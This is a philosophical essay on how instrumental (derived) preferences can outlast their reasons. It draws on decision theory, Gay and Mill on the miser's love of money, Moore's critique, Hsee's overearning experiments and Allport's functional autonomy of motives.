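# Derived and original preferences: when a learned preference outlives its reason

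## What makes a preference derived or original

A *derived preference* is one that an agent holds because the agent believes that its object leads to, or indicates, something else the agent prefers. For example, someone may prefer one lottery ticket to another because they believe it will win. If they stop believing this, the preference normally disappears. The wish to win may itself rest on a wish for what the money buys, and that on something further, but most people eventually reach a preference that they cannot explain by a further one. An *original preference* is one that does not rest on any other preference of the same agent. Philosophers and economists draw much the same distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic preferences, or between instrumental and terminal values.

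A derived preference can persist after the thing wanted has stopped serving the purpose the person wanted it for, or even if it never served that purpose. The person may come to treat the thing as worth having in itself. Psychologists of motivation study how this happens, while ethicists consider how much such a preference should count, for the person who has it and for everyone else.

### How a derived preference depends on belief

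*Preference Change*, by the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), describes a person offered a choice between two lottery tickets. The person has seen the number 12345 on the left-hand ticket, gives it a 0.001 per cent chance of winning, and has no preference between the two. Then they hear that 12345 is the winning number. They now give the left-hand ticket a 99.999 per cent chance, just short of certainty because they may have misread it, and clearly prefer it. Their wish to win has not changed. The new preference depends on both that wish and the belief about the ticket, so they would lose it if they stopped preferring wealth to poverty or learned that the announcer had read out the wrong number.

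Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, expresses this dependence in numbers. It distinguishes the utility of an outcome, roughly how much the agent wants it, from the expected utility of an act, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, a university applicant gives a place a utility of 20 and a rejection −10, both including the effort of applying, and gives not applying 0. If the chance of acceptance seems to be 0.4, applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so the applicant prefers to apply. The preference reverses when that chance falls below one third. At 0.3, for example, applying has an expected utility of −1, so the applicant prefers not to apply, despite wanting a place exactly as much as before.

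If an agent keeps only utilities and probabilities and works out everything else afresh each time, none of its derived preferences can outlast their reasons. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of an agent whose sister has pneumonia. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the agent gives her penicillin, but the value of penicillin appears nowhere in the formalism. Instrumental values are needed only when a planner has to save work. If some state B tends to lead to C however one gets to B, a planner who wants C can aim at B without planning the steps from B to C. Valuing B is then a shortcut that works as long as B still tends to lead to C. Human planners take many such shortcuts, and Yudkowsky doubts that they keep a full record of where each value came from.

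A *stored evaluation* is a learned feeling or estimate that something is good or bad, which the agent uses without recalculating that thing's consequences. A preference based on one can easily outlast its reason, because a change of belief affects it only if something prompts the agent to recalculate. This is also why a purely formal definition of original preferences doesn't help much here. The philosopher Richard Bradley, for example, defines them as preferences among complete possible worlds, from which the desirability of everything else follows mathematically. Strohmaier and Messerli object that a human mind cannot hold preferences over all possible worlds, and they look instead for states that people actually have.

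### Grounding and justification

The proposal gives two tests for whether a preference is derived. Under the grounding test, a preference is derived if another of the agent's preferences, together with a belief, determines it, where this relation is one-way and not causal. For example, if someone wants the winning ticket and believes the left one is the winner, that desire and belief together determine that they prefer the left one. Under the justification test, a preference is derived if another of the agent's preferences, together with a belief, gives them a good reason for it. If we keep asking someone why they have a preference, they eventually have no further reason to give and say that they just like one thing more than the other.

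The proviso about cause and effect matters because a preference can disappear along with a belief without being a derived preference. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all taste for social events after a letter brings news of a loved one's death. New information caused the change, as it did in the lottery. But the person's taste for company never rested on a belief that the loved one was alive, so what changed was an original preference.

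In a well-functioning mind, the two tests should pick out the same preferences, though Strohmaier and Messerli admit that this is an optimistic assumption. Suppose someone's preference for David Bowie over the Bee Gees grounds a preference for studying mathematics over sociology, and they have no information connecting the two. Their musical taste then settles the choice of subject without giving any reason for it, which is a local breakdown of rational agency. It would be worse if someone's preference for books over films grounded a preference for films over books.

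An observer also cannot tell from the content of two preferences which one is derived from the other. Some believers want to obey God because they want to do good and think that God commands it. Others want to do good because they want to obey God and think that God commands them to do good. The two groups may behave identically for a lifetime, but if both came to doubt that God commands the good, the first would lose its reason to obey and the second would lose its reason to do good.

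A preference can also be both original and derived. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a citizen who prefers democracy to authoritarianism for its own sake and also because they believe democracies are better at fighting corruption. This may be a single preference that has a justification and would remain without it, or two preferences with the same content; Strohmaier and Messerli think that which description is right is partly a question for psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep if the child did not. If the citizen learns that democracies are no less corrupt but still prefers democracy, it looks as though a derived preference has outlived its reason, when in fact the citizen also had an original preference from the start.

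A preference is original if it is not held for the sake of something else, even if other preferences came first. A fan may want the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win for no further reason, though nobody is born wanting that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Timothy Schroeder's theory of how such desires arise. In his account, a small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Its mother's presence so often comes before both that reward-based learning makes the child want her presence for its own sake, whether or not the child has noticed the connection. The earlier desires caused the later one but are not the child's reason for it. A derived preference can also be long-standing, as when a woman has wanted to be a doctor since she was six, but only ever to please her parents.

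An original preference can be conditional. Yudkowsky's agent would not save the sister if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. In that case another concern outweighs the wish to save her, and it would be odd to conclude that the agent wants her to live only as a means to something else. Some philosophers doubt that any preference is original, but people often distinguish original preferences from derived ones when they explain themselves.

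Neither test works well for a leftover preference. Suppose a commuter prefers the 7.10 train because it is quiet, and then a colleague mentions that it is now packed. When asked which trains are busy, the commuter correctly includes the 7.10, but still chooses it when asked which train they would like tomorrow. No current belief supports this preference, so on a strict reading of both tests it has become original. That can't be right, because a single reminder would probably remove it.

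Some philosophers would say that the commuter no longer has a derived preference. *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief* (Cox 2020) examines the view, championed most by Michael Smith, that an instrumental desire is partly made up of the desires and means-end beliefs that explain it. On this view, the commuter's desire ended when the belief did in March, so the answer "the 7.10" must come from a habit, a plan or a new original desire. The commuter seems to be a counterexample. Bringing wants into line with beliefs takes some mental work, and people often don't do it. A habit might explain the walk to the station, but not why the commuter, on holiday and nowhere near a train, still thinks of the 7.10 as the nice one. It makes more sense to call the preference derived and out of date if it goes away once the agent considers the want and the lost belief together,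 and to suspect an original preference only if it stays.

### What it means for a preference to become independent

A doctor tells a man with high blood pressure to walk for an hour a day, and he does it to lower his blood pressure. Years later a drug controls his blood pressure, but he still walks. Has his preference for walking become independent of its origin?

A derived preference has become original in a weak sense if it persists without its cause. The commuter's preference meets this standard too, and the man may never have considered that the drug made the walks unnecessary. A stronger claim is that the preference motivates him even when he knows that walking will bring no further benefit, such as health, company or better sleep. To check this, we need to know what he believes as well as what he does. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term functional autonomy for a motive that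 now operates independently of the motive it grew from.

Another claim is that the preference deserves weight of its own. Suppose his wife is thinking about a move to a flat beside a motorway, where he could not walk. Should she count the end of the walks as a loss to him, even if his health would not suffer? This is an ethical question, and watching him put his boots on every morning will not settle it. A preference can strongly motivate someone and still have no claim to be satisfied. Harry Frankfurt's drug addict, whom Strohmaier and Messerli also discuss, prefers taking the drug to abstaining but would prefer not to have that preference. The addict may act on the craving knowing all its consequences, and still say that it should count for nothing.

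### How the link can fail

*The link* is the factual connection, real or supposed, between the object of a derived preference and what the agent valued it for. There are three ways for it to fail:

- It was true and has ended. In an example of Yudkowsky's, someone has pocketed the car keys to go and buy chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. Until that moment it made sense to want the keys.
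- It holds only in some situations. Getting into the car is a useful step towards the supermarket, but not if the way in is to rip off the door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky borrows a programmer's phrase and calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction": a shortcut that works until it meets a case it does not fit, at which point the agent has to go back and work out the actual consequences.
- It was never true. The chooser misread the left-hand ticket, whose number was 12354, and it never had any better chance than the other.

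An agent who learns that the link between a preference and its goal has ended can still think well of their earlier choices, but one who learns that the link never held has to judge all those choices failures, at least as means to that goal, even though they may have felt just as sensible at the time. It is harder to discover that a link holds only in some situations, because the preference still serves its goal in the familiar setting, and an agent who never leaves that setting sees no sign of trouble.

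Introspection is little help in telling derived preferences from original ones. Yudkowsky suspects that the human mind does not clearly distinguish means from ends, so that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief in the way that sight feels different from sound. Even "we should reduce crime", which sounds like an end in itself, turns out to rest on concern for people's lives and happiness. Usually the only way to tell is to imagine that the means no longer serves the end and see whether the person would still want it, but people's answers about imaginary cases are not always reliable.

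### Evolution and the agent's own reasons

A taste for sweet things is original by both the grounding test and the justification test, because survival was never the eater's reason for liking sugar. It resembles a derived preference with a lapsed link only in that sweet food helped people's ancestors to survive and a great deal of it now harms their descendants. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) insists that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about how it came to exist, namely that its advantage over the alternatives played a significant causal part in producing it. That claim about a population's history doesn't imply that a child who likes biscuits wishes to survive or has beliefs about calories. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Adaptation Executors* points out that if taste adjusted to maximise fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients in their diet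 would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Someone who learns the evolutionary story therefore doesn't discover that a belief behind their sweet tooth was false, since there was no such belief. By contrast, a hiker who eats a sugar lump for energy has a derived preference, which should go as soon as the hiker hears that the lump is saccharin, even if the liking for the taste remains.

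## Money: when a means is wanted for itself

Moralists have long accused misers of mistaking the means for the end. Suppose a retired grocer has £400,000 in the bank, no family, and such modest habits that a tenth of the money would support him for the rest of his life. Like everyone else, he first wanted money for what it would buy. He now buys almost nothing, but he goes on saving and checks his balance every evening.

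The grocer may still have ordinary reasons to save. If he fears a long illness, or wants to leave everything to a hospital, his preference for money is derived and still depends on those reasons. Money has become an *acquired end* for him if he once wanted it only as a means and now wants it for its own sake. To find out whether this has happened, we would have to take his other reasons away. Suppose an insurer guarantees him good care for life, and he doesn't mind who inherits. If it still hurts him to spend £50, he seems to want the money for itself.

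Even then, he probably doesn't want the banknotes as such. If the government withdrew the currency, he would hurry to exchange them. He cares about being able to buy things, even if he never does, and that depends on shops accepting the money. The miser is therefore a less pure example of wanting money for itself than he first appears, because he would probably lose interest in money that could buy nothing, even though he has stopped wanting most of what money buys.

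### Gay's account of association

John Gay, an English clergyman (not the playwright), gave an early explanation of how people come to want a means for itself. He taught briefly at Cambridge and spent most of his life as a country pastor (Schneewind 2012, *John Gay*). Philosophers remember him for one dissertation, published in 1731 as the preface to a translated treatise on the problem of evil.

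Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, calls Gay the first utilitarian because no earlier modern philosopher had claimed that moral action aims at universal happiness. Gay also had to explain why people approve of kindness, and practise it, without seeming to calculate what they will gain. His contemporary Francis Hutcheson thought people have a moral sense, a natural capacity to approve of what is good. Gay thought they acquire such motives through association, the tendency of an idea to bring to mind others that have often occurred with it.

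In Gay's account, a person perceives or imagines that something will promote their happiness. They then "annex pleasure" to it, and the two ideas become so closely tied that neither can come to mind without the other. An imagined benefit is enough, so association can give someone a taste for a thing that never did them any good. Lustila notes that these associations feel like instincts, which would explain why a person who looks inward finds no trace of the original reason.

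The account fits the grocer well. As a boy he found that coins brought sweets, and later they brought stock for the shop and the respect of his neighbours. Pleasure followed money so often that a full till began to please him by itself. If he later loses his taste for sweets and stops caring what the neighbours think, the association between money and pleasure can remain, because it came from past experience, not from a current estimate of what money will do for him.

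Gay described another way people stop thinking about the happiness a thing serves. They form principles from experience and use them as "resting places" when they deliberate, so they can decide quickly without weighing everything again. Such a principle closely resembles a stored evaluation. Gay considered it a kind of prejudice, one that people rarely examine and find hard to root out.

If the grocer is relying only on a resting place, such as the rule that more money is always better, he may drop that rule once he thinks about what he needs. If association has changed what he enjoys, he can agree that he has no use for the money and still enjoy having it. His refusal to spend doesn't by itself show which process has occurred.

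Gay thought association favours morality only because people depend on one another for their happiness, not because it is moral in itself. His own example of the process was envy. Lustila traces Gay's influence through David Hartley and James Mill to Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, who used the same argument about association in his defence of utilitarianism.

### Mill's argument that money becomes part of happiness

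John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), wanted to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He held that the sole evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it, much as the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Everyone desires their own happiness, so happiness is at least one end. To show that it is the only one, Mill had to show that people never desire anything else. But he admitted that many people desire virtue for its own sake and that some desire money in the same way. He used the love of money to explain why this didn't refute him:

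1. Money starts out with no more appeal than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it only for the things it will buy.
2. Because money helps them to satisfy so many other desires, they come to associate it with satisfaction.
3. Some of them then want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire can go on growing while their desires for the things it buys are fading.
4. Having money now makes such a person happy, and failing to get it makes them unhappy. It has become part of their happiness, as music or health may be.
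5. Whatever people desire is therefore either a means to happiness or a part of it, so happiness is still the only end.

The third step contains Mill's best evidence that the preference has changed. A derived preference for money should weaken as someone loses interest in what money buys. If the love of money grows instead, something other than those purchases must be sustaining it. But Mill offers no figures, and a cautious saver could show the same pattern, since people who want fewer goods as they age may also have more reason to fear illness.

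Money is a better example for Mill than power or fame. He thought that power and fame give some immediate pleasure that at least seems natural, so a person might enjoy them a little even if they led to nothing else. In his view, nobody is born liking money.

Mill also recognised that people can keep pursuing something after it stops giving them pleasure. He distinguished desire from will, which grows out of desire but can later separate from it. People often keep doing out of habit what they first did for a reason, sometimes without noticing and sometimes against their deliberate preference. If the grocer gets no pleasure from his balance and cannot break the habit of saving, money is not part of his happiness. Mill adds that pursuing something out of habit is no reason to presume that it is good in itself.

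### Moore's and Sidgwick's objections

In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore calls Mill's conclusion that money can be part of happiness "contemptible nonsense". Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore objects that pleasure is a feeling in someone's mind and coins are not, so coins cannot be part of pleasure. If coins and feelings of pleasure are not distinct, he writes, we may as well say that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral.

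Moore believed that Mill called money a part of happiness to escape a contradiction. Mill holds that money is desirable only as a means, but he also admits that some people desire it for itself. If people's desire for something shows that it is desirable, then money must be desirable as an end. Moore argues that by treating a means to happiness as a part of happiness, Mill gives up the distinction between means and ends on which his whole theory depends. Moore thinks Mill confused two senses of "end": what people desire, and what is desirable, meaning worth desiring.

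Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, made a milder complaint. He agreed that money could be neither pleasure nor the absence of pain, but attributed Mill's mistake to loose wording, which he thought forgivable in a book for a wide audience. Mill also writes of "sources of happiness" and "sources of pleasure", which Sidgwick took to be closer to what Mill meant. On this reading, Mill was contrasting a person who values money only for buying things with a miser who gets pleasure simply from knowing he has it.

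This reading suggests the best reply to Moore. The grocer's enjoyment of having £400,000 can be part of his happiness even though the money cannot, just as a music lover's happiness can include the enjoyment of listening to a violin but not the violin itself. Mill's wording supports this, since he says that mere possession makes such a person happy, and that people who love virtue do so because the consciousness of it is a pleasure or the lack of it a pain. Moore's point about the coins therefore counts more against one of Mill's phrases than against his view.

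But if the grocer's pleasure is what matters, money is again a means to it. He used to get the pleasure by spending money and now gets it more directly, by owning money, but money has not become an end. Mill would answer that "desiring a thing for itself" and "finding the thought of it pleasant" are two names for the same psychological fact.

A choice between two futures suggests that wanting money differs from wanting the pleasure of having it. In the first, the grocer's money is safe, but for the rest of his life the bank sends him false statements showing that he has lost everything. In the second, thieves take the money, but the bank keeps sending statements that show it is still there. He has to choose now, and will then forget that he chose. If he wants the pleasure of having money, he should choose the second. If he chooses the first, he wants the money itself more than that pleasure.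 Mill could reply that the thought of the first future must please the grocer more when he chooses. That may be true, but it would only show that he likes the thought of getting what he wants, which would still be something other than his own happiness.

The reply also does less to answer Moore's complaint about what is desired and what is desirable. Mill could say that desire is only evidence of desirability and can mislead, but he would then have to explain when it does. He needs to explain this because, in his own description, the miser "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by possessing money. Someone who only thinks so is pursuing money as part of a happiness it will not bring. Mill plausibly explains how people come to enjoy a former means for itself, but this explanation alone cannot establish that the thing is worth having.

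### Why Mill wants people to love virtue for itself

Mill thought that the love of virtue begins in the same way as the love of money. People at first desire virtue only because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and association then makes it attractive in itself. So he could not object to the miser's preference on the ground that it was once derived. He was glad that people acquire new ends in this way, because life would otherwise offer few sources of happiness. He thought that some acquired pleasures last longer than the primitive ones, fill more of a person's life and can even be more intense.

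Mill distinguished the love of money from the love of virtue by their effects on other people. He thought the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to society, while a disinterested love of virtue benefits others more than anything else a person can have. He concluded that utilitarians should tolerate and even approve of the love of money until it does more harm than good, but should encourage the love of virtue as strongly as they can.

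The grocer may reach that point sooner than he expects. He has cheated nobody, and Mill would count the pleasure he takes in his balance as real. But £360,000 that he will never need could do a great deal for other people, and his pleasure would have to outweigh that. Mill does not discuss here the more general question of whether a preference like his deserves some weight just because he now has it.

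Mill also had a reason to want virtue to become independent of the benefits that first recommended it. A person who is honest only when honesty seems likely to bring some advantage, or to please, will sometimes misjudge the case or give in to temptation. Both that person and others need to be able to rely on the person's conduct, and Mill thought only habit could make it that certain. He therefore wanted people to love virtue as an end, even when it does not produce the good results that made it a virtue. He still considered this independence a means to good rather than a good in itself. By the same reasoning, he had no cause to want the grocer's saving to become equally firm, since a fixed habit of never spending benefits hardly anyone.

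### Points and ice cream

Mill said that we have to observe ourselves and others to find out what people desire for its own sake. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues have since studied the related question of whether people in a laboratory will work for tokens or earnings that do them no further good.

*Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. It has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want. In one of the experiments, as summarised in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the vanilla.

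A second group had the same choice with points added. The six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task 100. Participants could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 points for pistachio. The points changed neither the work nor the ice cream, but more than half of this group chose the longer task and the pistachio. Three further studies found similar effects.

Hsee and colleagues attribute the results to illusions that a medium can create. In the ice-cream experiment, the medium created an illusion of advantage, because 100 points look like a better reward than 60. A medium can also make an uncertain outcome look certain, as when someone is sure to receive points but not sure to receive the prize. It can also hide diminishing returns. If each hour of work earns the same number of points, a worker may not notice that each hour adds less than the last to their final reward.

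These results do not show that the students wanted points for their own sake, because they exchanged the points for ice cream and had no chance to keep them. More points usually buy something better, so the students may have relied on a stored evaluation where it did not fit. But they knew what 60 and 100 points would buy, and many still chose differently from the first group.

Van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda (2004) found that frequent-flier points influenced people's choice between two airlines. In *Means versus Ends*, a doctoral dissertation in marketing, Hsieh (2013) cited this study and said that the robustness of the effect and the psychology behind it were still unclear. In three experiments, Hsieh found that people who believed that things can change relied on reward points more than people who believed that things are fixed, apparently because the first group paid more attention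 to the process of earning and the second to the final reward.

One of Hsieh's findings makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to a failure to think ahead. People who believed in change remained susceptible to points even when advertising encouraged them to focus on the final reward. People who believed in fixedness became susceptible when advertising drew their attention to the points. These studies support the idea that a medium can influence choices, but none repeated the ice-cream experiment exactly or made the points worthless to see whether people would still want them.

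### Earning more chocolates than one can eat

Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, came closer to the miser's situation by testing whether people go on earning when they have more than they can use. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes the set-up. Each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music, which stood for leisure, and could press a button to interrupt it with a brief noise like the sawing of wood, which stood for work. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses and low earners got one for every 120. Participants could eat their chocolates after this phase, but they knew from the start that they could not take any away, which ruled out saving them for later or for someone else.

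The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned only 2.5. Those averages imply that the high earners listened to roughly 215 bursts of noise and the low earners to roughly 300, so the high earners did more than two-thirds as much work despite earning six times as much per burst. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

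A second experiment used jokes on a screen instead of chocolates. Participants had three minutes to get through all the jokes they had earned, so anyone who earned too many saw them flash past too quickly to enjoy. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average. People who began working without further instruction earned 11.3. People who were first asked to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being significantly happier at the end.

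The effect of that question is the best evidence that the participants did not want the earnings for their own sake. Someone who valued having a large number of jokes for its own sake would have had little reason to aim for fewer because a researcher asked a question. It seems more likely that most people had not considered how many they could use, and changed their plans once they did.

The chocolate experiment complicates this a little. HuffPost reports that the high earners had predicted they would eat 3.75 chocolates, close to the number they ate. If so, they had already thought about their appetite and still earned far too many. In the joke experiment, people were asked how many to earn, and the question may have worked because it gave them a target. Knowing how much they can use doesn't help people much unless they apply it when deciding whether to stop.

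The researchers also capped earnings. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game* reports that people stopped working when they reached the cap, and were happier both while earning and afterwards. It concludes that they did not enjoy the work for its own sake. This seems right, but it leaves open the question about accumulation. The grocer might also close his shop if his customers could no longer pay him, because he likes the growing balance and not the work.

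In *Overearning*, a post on the blog of the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, Andy Lattal, a West Virginia University psychologist who studies how consequences shape behaviour, objected to the label "mindless". He argued that the researchers had not investigated which part of the task was rewarding, and that accumulation itself might have been rewarding. In his view, they had shown only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate. The joke experiment gives some reason to doubt his explanation, since people accumulated much less after being asked one question. It does not rule out the explanation, because reaching a target can be satisfying too, and because extra jokes spoiled the others while extra chocolates did not.

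Hsee does not claim that the results apply directly to real life and has called for field studies. Outside the laboratory it is much harder to say when somebody has earned too much, because they may be saving for emergencies or for their children. Both sets of experiments are better evidence that people fail to think about what they need than that they want points, chocolates or jokes for their own sake.

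The experiments could hardly have produced a miser, because the participants had only a few minutes with an unfamiliar token or button, while the grocer had a lifetime in which money kept leading to things he enjoyed. A fairer test of Gay's and Mill's account would be to convince people who had earned and spent a token for years that it would never buy anything again. If they thought this over and still worked to get more of it, they would want the token for itself.

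## Allport's ex-sailor and the functional autonomy of motives

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) that adult motives in general develop in much the same way as the love of money in Mill's miser. He held that an adult purpose grows out of an earlier one, and ultimately out of the bodily needs of infancy, but at some point stops depending on them. The bond that remains is "historical, not functional". He compared this to a tree that no longer gets its food from the seed it grew from.

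Allport was arguing against the two leading accounts of motivation at the time. Psychoanalysts traced a vast range of adult interests to the sexual instinct, and Sigmund Freud held that the id, the part of the mind that contains the basic drives, never changes. The psychologist William McDougall traced adult interests to a short list of inborn instincts. Allport reports that in McDougall's theory, a mother, a kindly old philanthropist and an enthusiastic collector of bric-a-brac all get their energy from the parental instinct.

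A motive that depends on an old drive in this way is not a derived preference. The collector doesn't buy china dogs because she believes they will help her bring up children, and McDougall would say the instinct powers her collecting whether or not she knows it. Allport denied that such drives still power adult motives. But many of his examples are about people who have lost an ordinary reason for what they do, such as earning a living. Those examples are directly relevant to derived preferences but less effective against McDougall, because a man who no longer needs the money from his work might still get his energy for it from some instinct.

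Allport also argued more generally against short lists of drives, because psychologists could not agree on what belonged on them. The philosopher John Dewey had already made the same complaint, and McDougall had replied in *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924) that if the lists disagree, psychologists should improve them. McDougall's reply seems right, so Allport's case has to rest on his examples.

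### The sailor, the workman and the mother

A man goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea as much as ever, perhaps more. Allport concluded that the longing no longer depends on the motive it grew from.

The banker's longing for the sea clearly doesn't depend on the wages. But he may have found a new reason for it. Perhaps the sea is the only place where his clients can't reach him. His longing would then be functionally autonomous in Allport's sense, because the original motive is gone. It would still be a derived preference, because he would lose it if he found peace and quiet somewhere else.

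It is also unclear whether the wages made him love the sea. Allport describes the sea as a stimulus that the young sailor associated with getting fed, which is close to Gay's account of how people come to love money. But the wages may only have got him on board, where he discovered that he liked the sea, just as someone whose aunt drags them to a concert may discover that they like Brahms. If so, his love of the sea never depended on the wages, and it is not a case of a preference outliving its reason. To find out, we could compare sailors who earned good money with others who spent as long at sea for very little pay. If Allport's association made the sea attractive, the first group should miss it more.

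The good workman is a more convincing example. High standards once brought him security and praise. Now builders put up cheap houses in a hurry, and his standards cost him money, but he still cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job. Unlike the banker, who may only long for the sea, the workman keeps acting on his preference despite the cost. He may be avoiding the shame he would feel at bad work, but that shame would itself need explaining, since he feels it even when nobody else would mind.

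Allport's third example is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after it because she fears the neighbours and the law, because she has a habit of doing any job well, or because she dimly hopes for support in her old age. As she cares for the child, she comes to love it. The child becomes a criminal who drains her money and strength. The neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer obliges her to help, but she stands by him. Nearly all her original reasons have gone or now count against what she does, so this is the best of the three examples against the view that those reasons still sustain her. It is weaker against McDougall, who could say that her parental instinct was slow to awaken.

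All three are types, not people Allport studied. He writes that the sailor "may have" acquired his love of the sea while earning a living, and that the miser "perhaps" learned thrift from necessity. He had to guess at the earlier motives, which is a serious weakness because his thesis is that a present motive has become independent of a particular earlier one.

### Habits, fears and skills

Allport thought that experiments and clinical cases gave sharper evidence, some of it from animals. Rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often kept performing it when they were full. Rats that had learned a long and difficult path to a goal kept using it for a time, even after learning a short and easy one. One experimenter twice put collodion, a solution that dries to a film, on rats' ears. These rats made more cleaning movements than other rats, and they were still making a great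 many a month after the experiment began, though a microscope showed no trace of irritation.

These rats went on doing something after its original cause had gone, but that doesn't show they wanted to do it. An animal can take the long way round from habit, without preferring it. The experiments also don't establish that the habits were permanent, as Allport acknowledged in the case of the ear-cleaning. His mollusc is even weaker evidence. It normally burrows and reappears with the tide, and it kept up this rhythm for several days in a laboratory, but an internal clock would explain that without any motive.

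The experiments on unfinished tasks do involve motives. People interrupted in the middle of a task tend to return to it, even against considerable opposition, and trivial tasks can bother them until they finish. Allport saw no reason to explain this by rivalry or any other basic need. He may have been right, but the wish to finish a jigsaw is a new motive that normally ends when the jigsaw is complete, so it provides little evidence about whether an old motive can survive the loss of its reason.

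Phobias are better evidence that a stored evaluation can resist reflection. The writer W. E. Leonard traced his intense phobia to an early fright from a locomotive. He could explain why he had been frightened then but not why he still was, and the explanation brought him no relief. One reminder would probably change the commuter's mind about the 7.10 train, but Leonard's fear stayed even after he had thought at length about its origin. But a phobia is not an acquired end, because people with phobias generally want to be rid of them, as Frankfurt's addict wants to be rid of his craving.

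Allport also drew on studies that found a positive relation between ability and interest. He inferred that people often learn a skill for some outside reason and then become interested in it. The correlation alone can't establish this, because people also practise things that already interest them. Allport also described a student who takes a course because it is compulsory or meets at a convenient hour, and then becomes absorbed in the subject for life. This example is more persuasive because the interest came second, but the student, like the sailor, may have discovered something to like. In another example, factory workers sped up for a special incentive and kept up the pace after it ended. This looks like a habit, and there is no sign that they had come to love working fast.

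### McDougall's objection

Allport took much of his idea from Woodworth (1918), who in *Dynamic Psychology* distinguished mechanisms, which are roughly ways of doing things, from drives, which set mechanisms going. Woodworth argued that mechanisms can themselves become drives. A man may enter a line of business purely for the money, but as he masters its problems he becomes interested in them for their own sake. People who have to shift a heavy stone soon treat the job as a contest with the stone. Woodworth insisted that the new drives are specific. A chess player is interested in chess itself, rather than having a general curiosity that could equally have gone into golf.

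McDougall asked why, in that case, habits do not gain more driving force as people perfect them. Adults are extremely practised at walking, speaking and dressing. Yet they walk to get somewhere and dress to keep warm or look respectable, and the skill itself doesn't push them to use it. In his 1924 article McDougall called motor habits "mere inert machinery" that needs an impulse from an instinct to set it in motion. He accepted that sentiments, such as patriotism or parental love, have a force of their own, but only because they incorporate instincts.

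Allport thought the objection required a change in Woodworth's formula. He answered that only unfinished skills and pursuits drive people. A child who is learning to walk does so for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to master the car. Once they have the skill, they use it for other purposes. Lasting interests keep their force because nobody ever completes them. A scientist always has another problem to solve, and a craftsman's skill is never perfect.

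Woodworth had already largely made the correction that Allport presents here. He limited his claim to mechanisms that work fairly well but have not become "entirely automatic". His reason was that people enjoy overcoming difficulties, so an action bores them when it presents none and annoys them when it is too difficult.

The retired grocer fits this answer fairly well, because he can always save more. But he could also always collect more string, and he feels no urge to. The lack of an end may help keep someone at a pursuit, but it can't explain why they care about that pursuit and not another.

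The ex-sailor doesn't fit this explanation well, because he was presumably a competent seaman when he left and isn't troubled by a skill he never mastered. His life at sea could be called interrupted, like a task in an experiment, though it had no final step left to complete. The man who began walking for his blood pressure is even harder to fit in, since he has known how to walk since he was about one. Allport concedes in a footnote that some people seem to like walking, talking or dressing for its own sake, the same activities McDougall used in his objection.

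A better answer would separate habits from likings. Practice makes an action automatic, but it need not make anyone want to perform it. The ex-sailor misses being at sea, and he could miss it just as much whether he had sailed well or badly. McDougall's point about walking and dressing is correct, but it concerns habits, so it does not count against the ex-sailor example. McDougall could still say that the man's love of the sea gets its force from an instinct, but he would have to say which one. If the parental instinct can explain both philanthropy and bric-a-brac, almost any liking can be attributed to some instinct.

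### A hidden reward or slow fading

In 1940 the philosopher Peter Bertocci published a critique of Allport's theory, and the two men debated until Allport's death. In his first reply, quoted in *The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (Connelly, 1973), Allport thought it more reasonable to take a motive at face value unless someone could prove that an instinct or an infantile fixation sustained it. He added that such proofs were rare.

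That is a sensible answer to someone who sees infantile drives everywhere. But a motive's face value is weak evidence, since people are poor at telling their own derived preferences from their original ones. A motive may also have lasted for more ordinary reasons that don't require an instinct. It may still bring some reward that nobody has noticed, or it may be fading slowly.

The first possible explanation is that the activity still brings a hidden reward. The banker may long for the sea because it gives him quiet, company, or the feeling of being twenty again. The miser may save because each deposit calms an old fear of poverty, even though he would agree he is in no danger of it. To test such an explanation, we would have to provide the supposed reward in some other way, or remove it from the activity, and make sure the person knows. For example, the banker could spend a month in a mountain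 hut without a telephone. If he comes back rested and no longer thinks about boats, he wanted quiet. Quiet was not the reason, or not all of it, if he still wants to sail.

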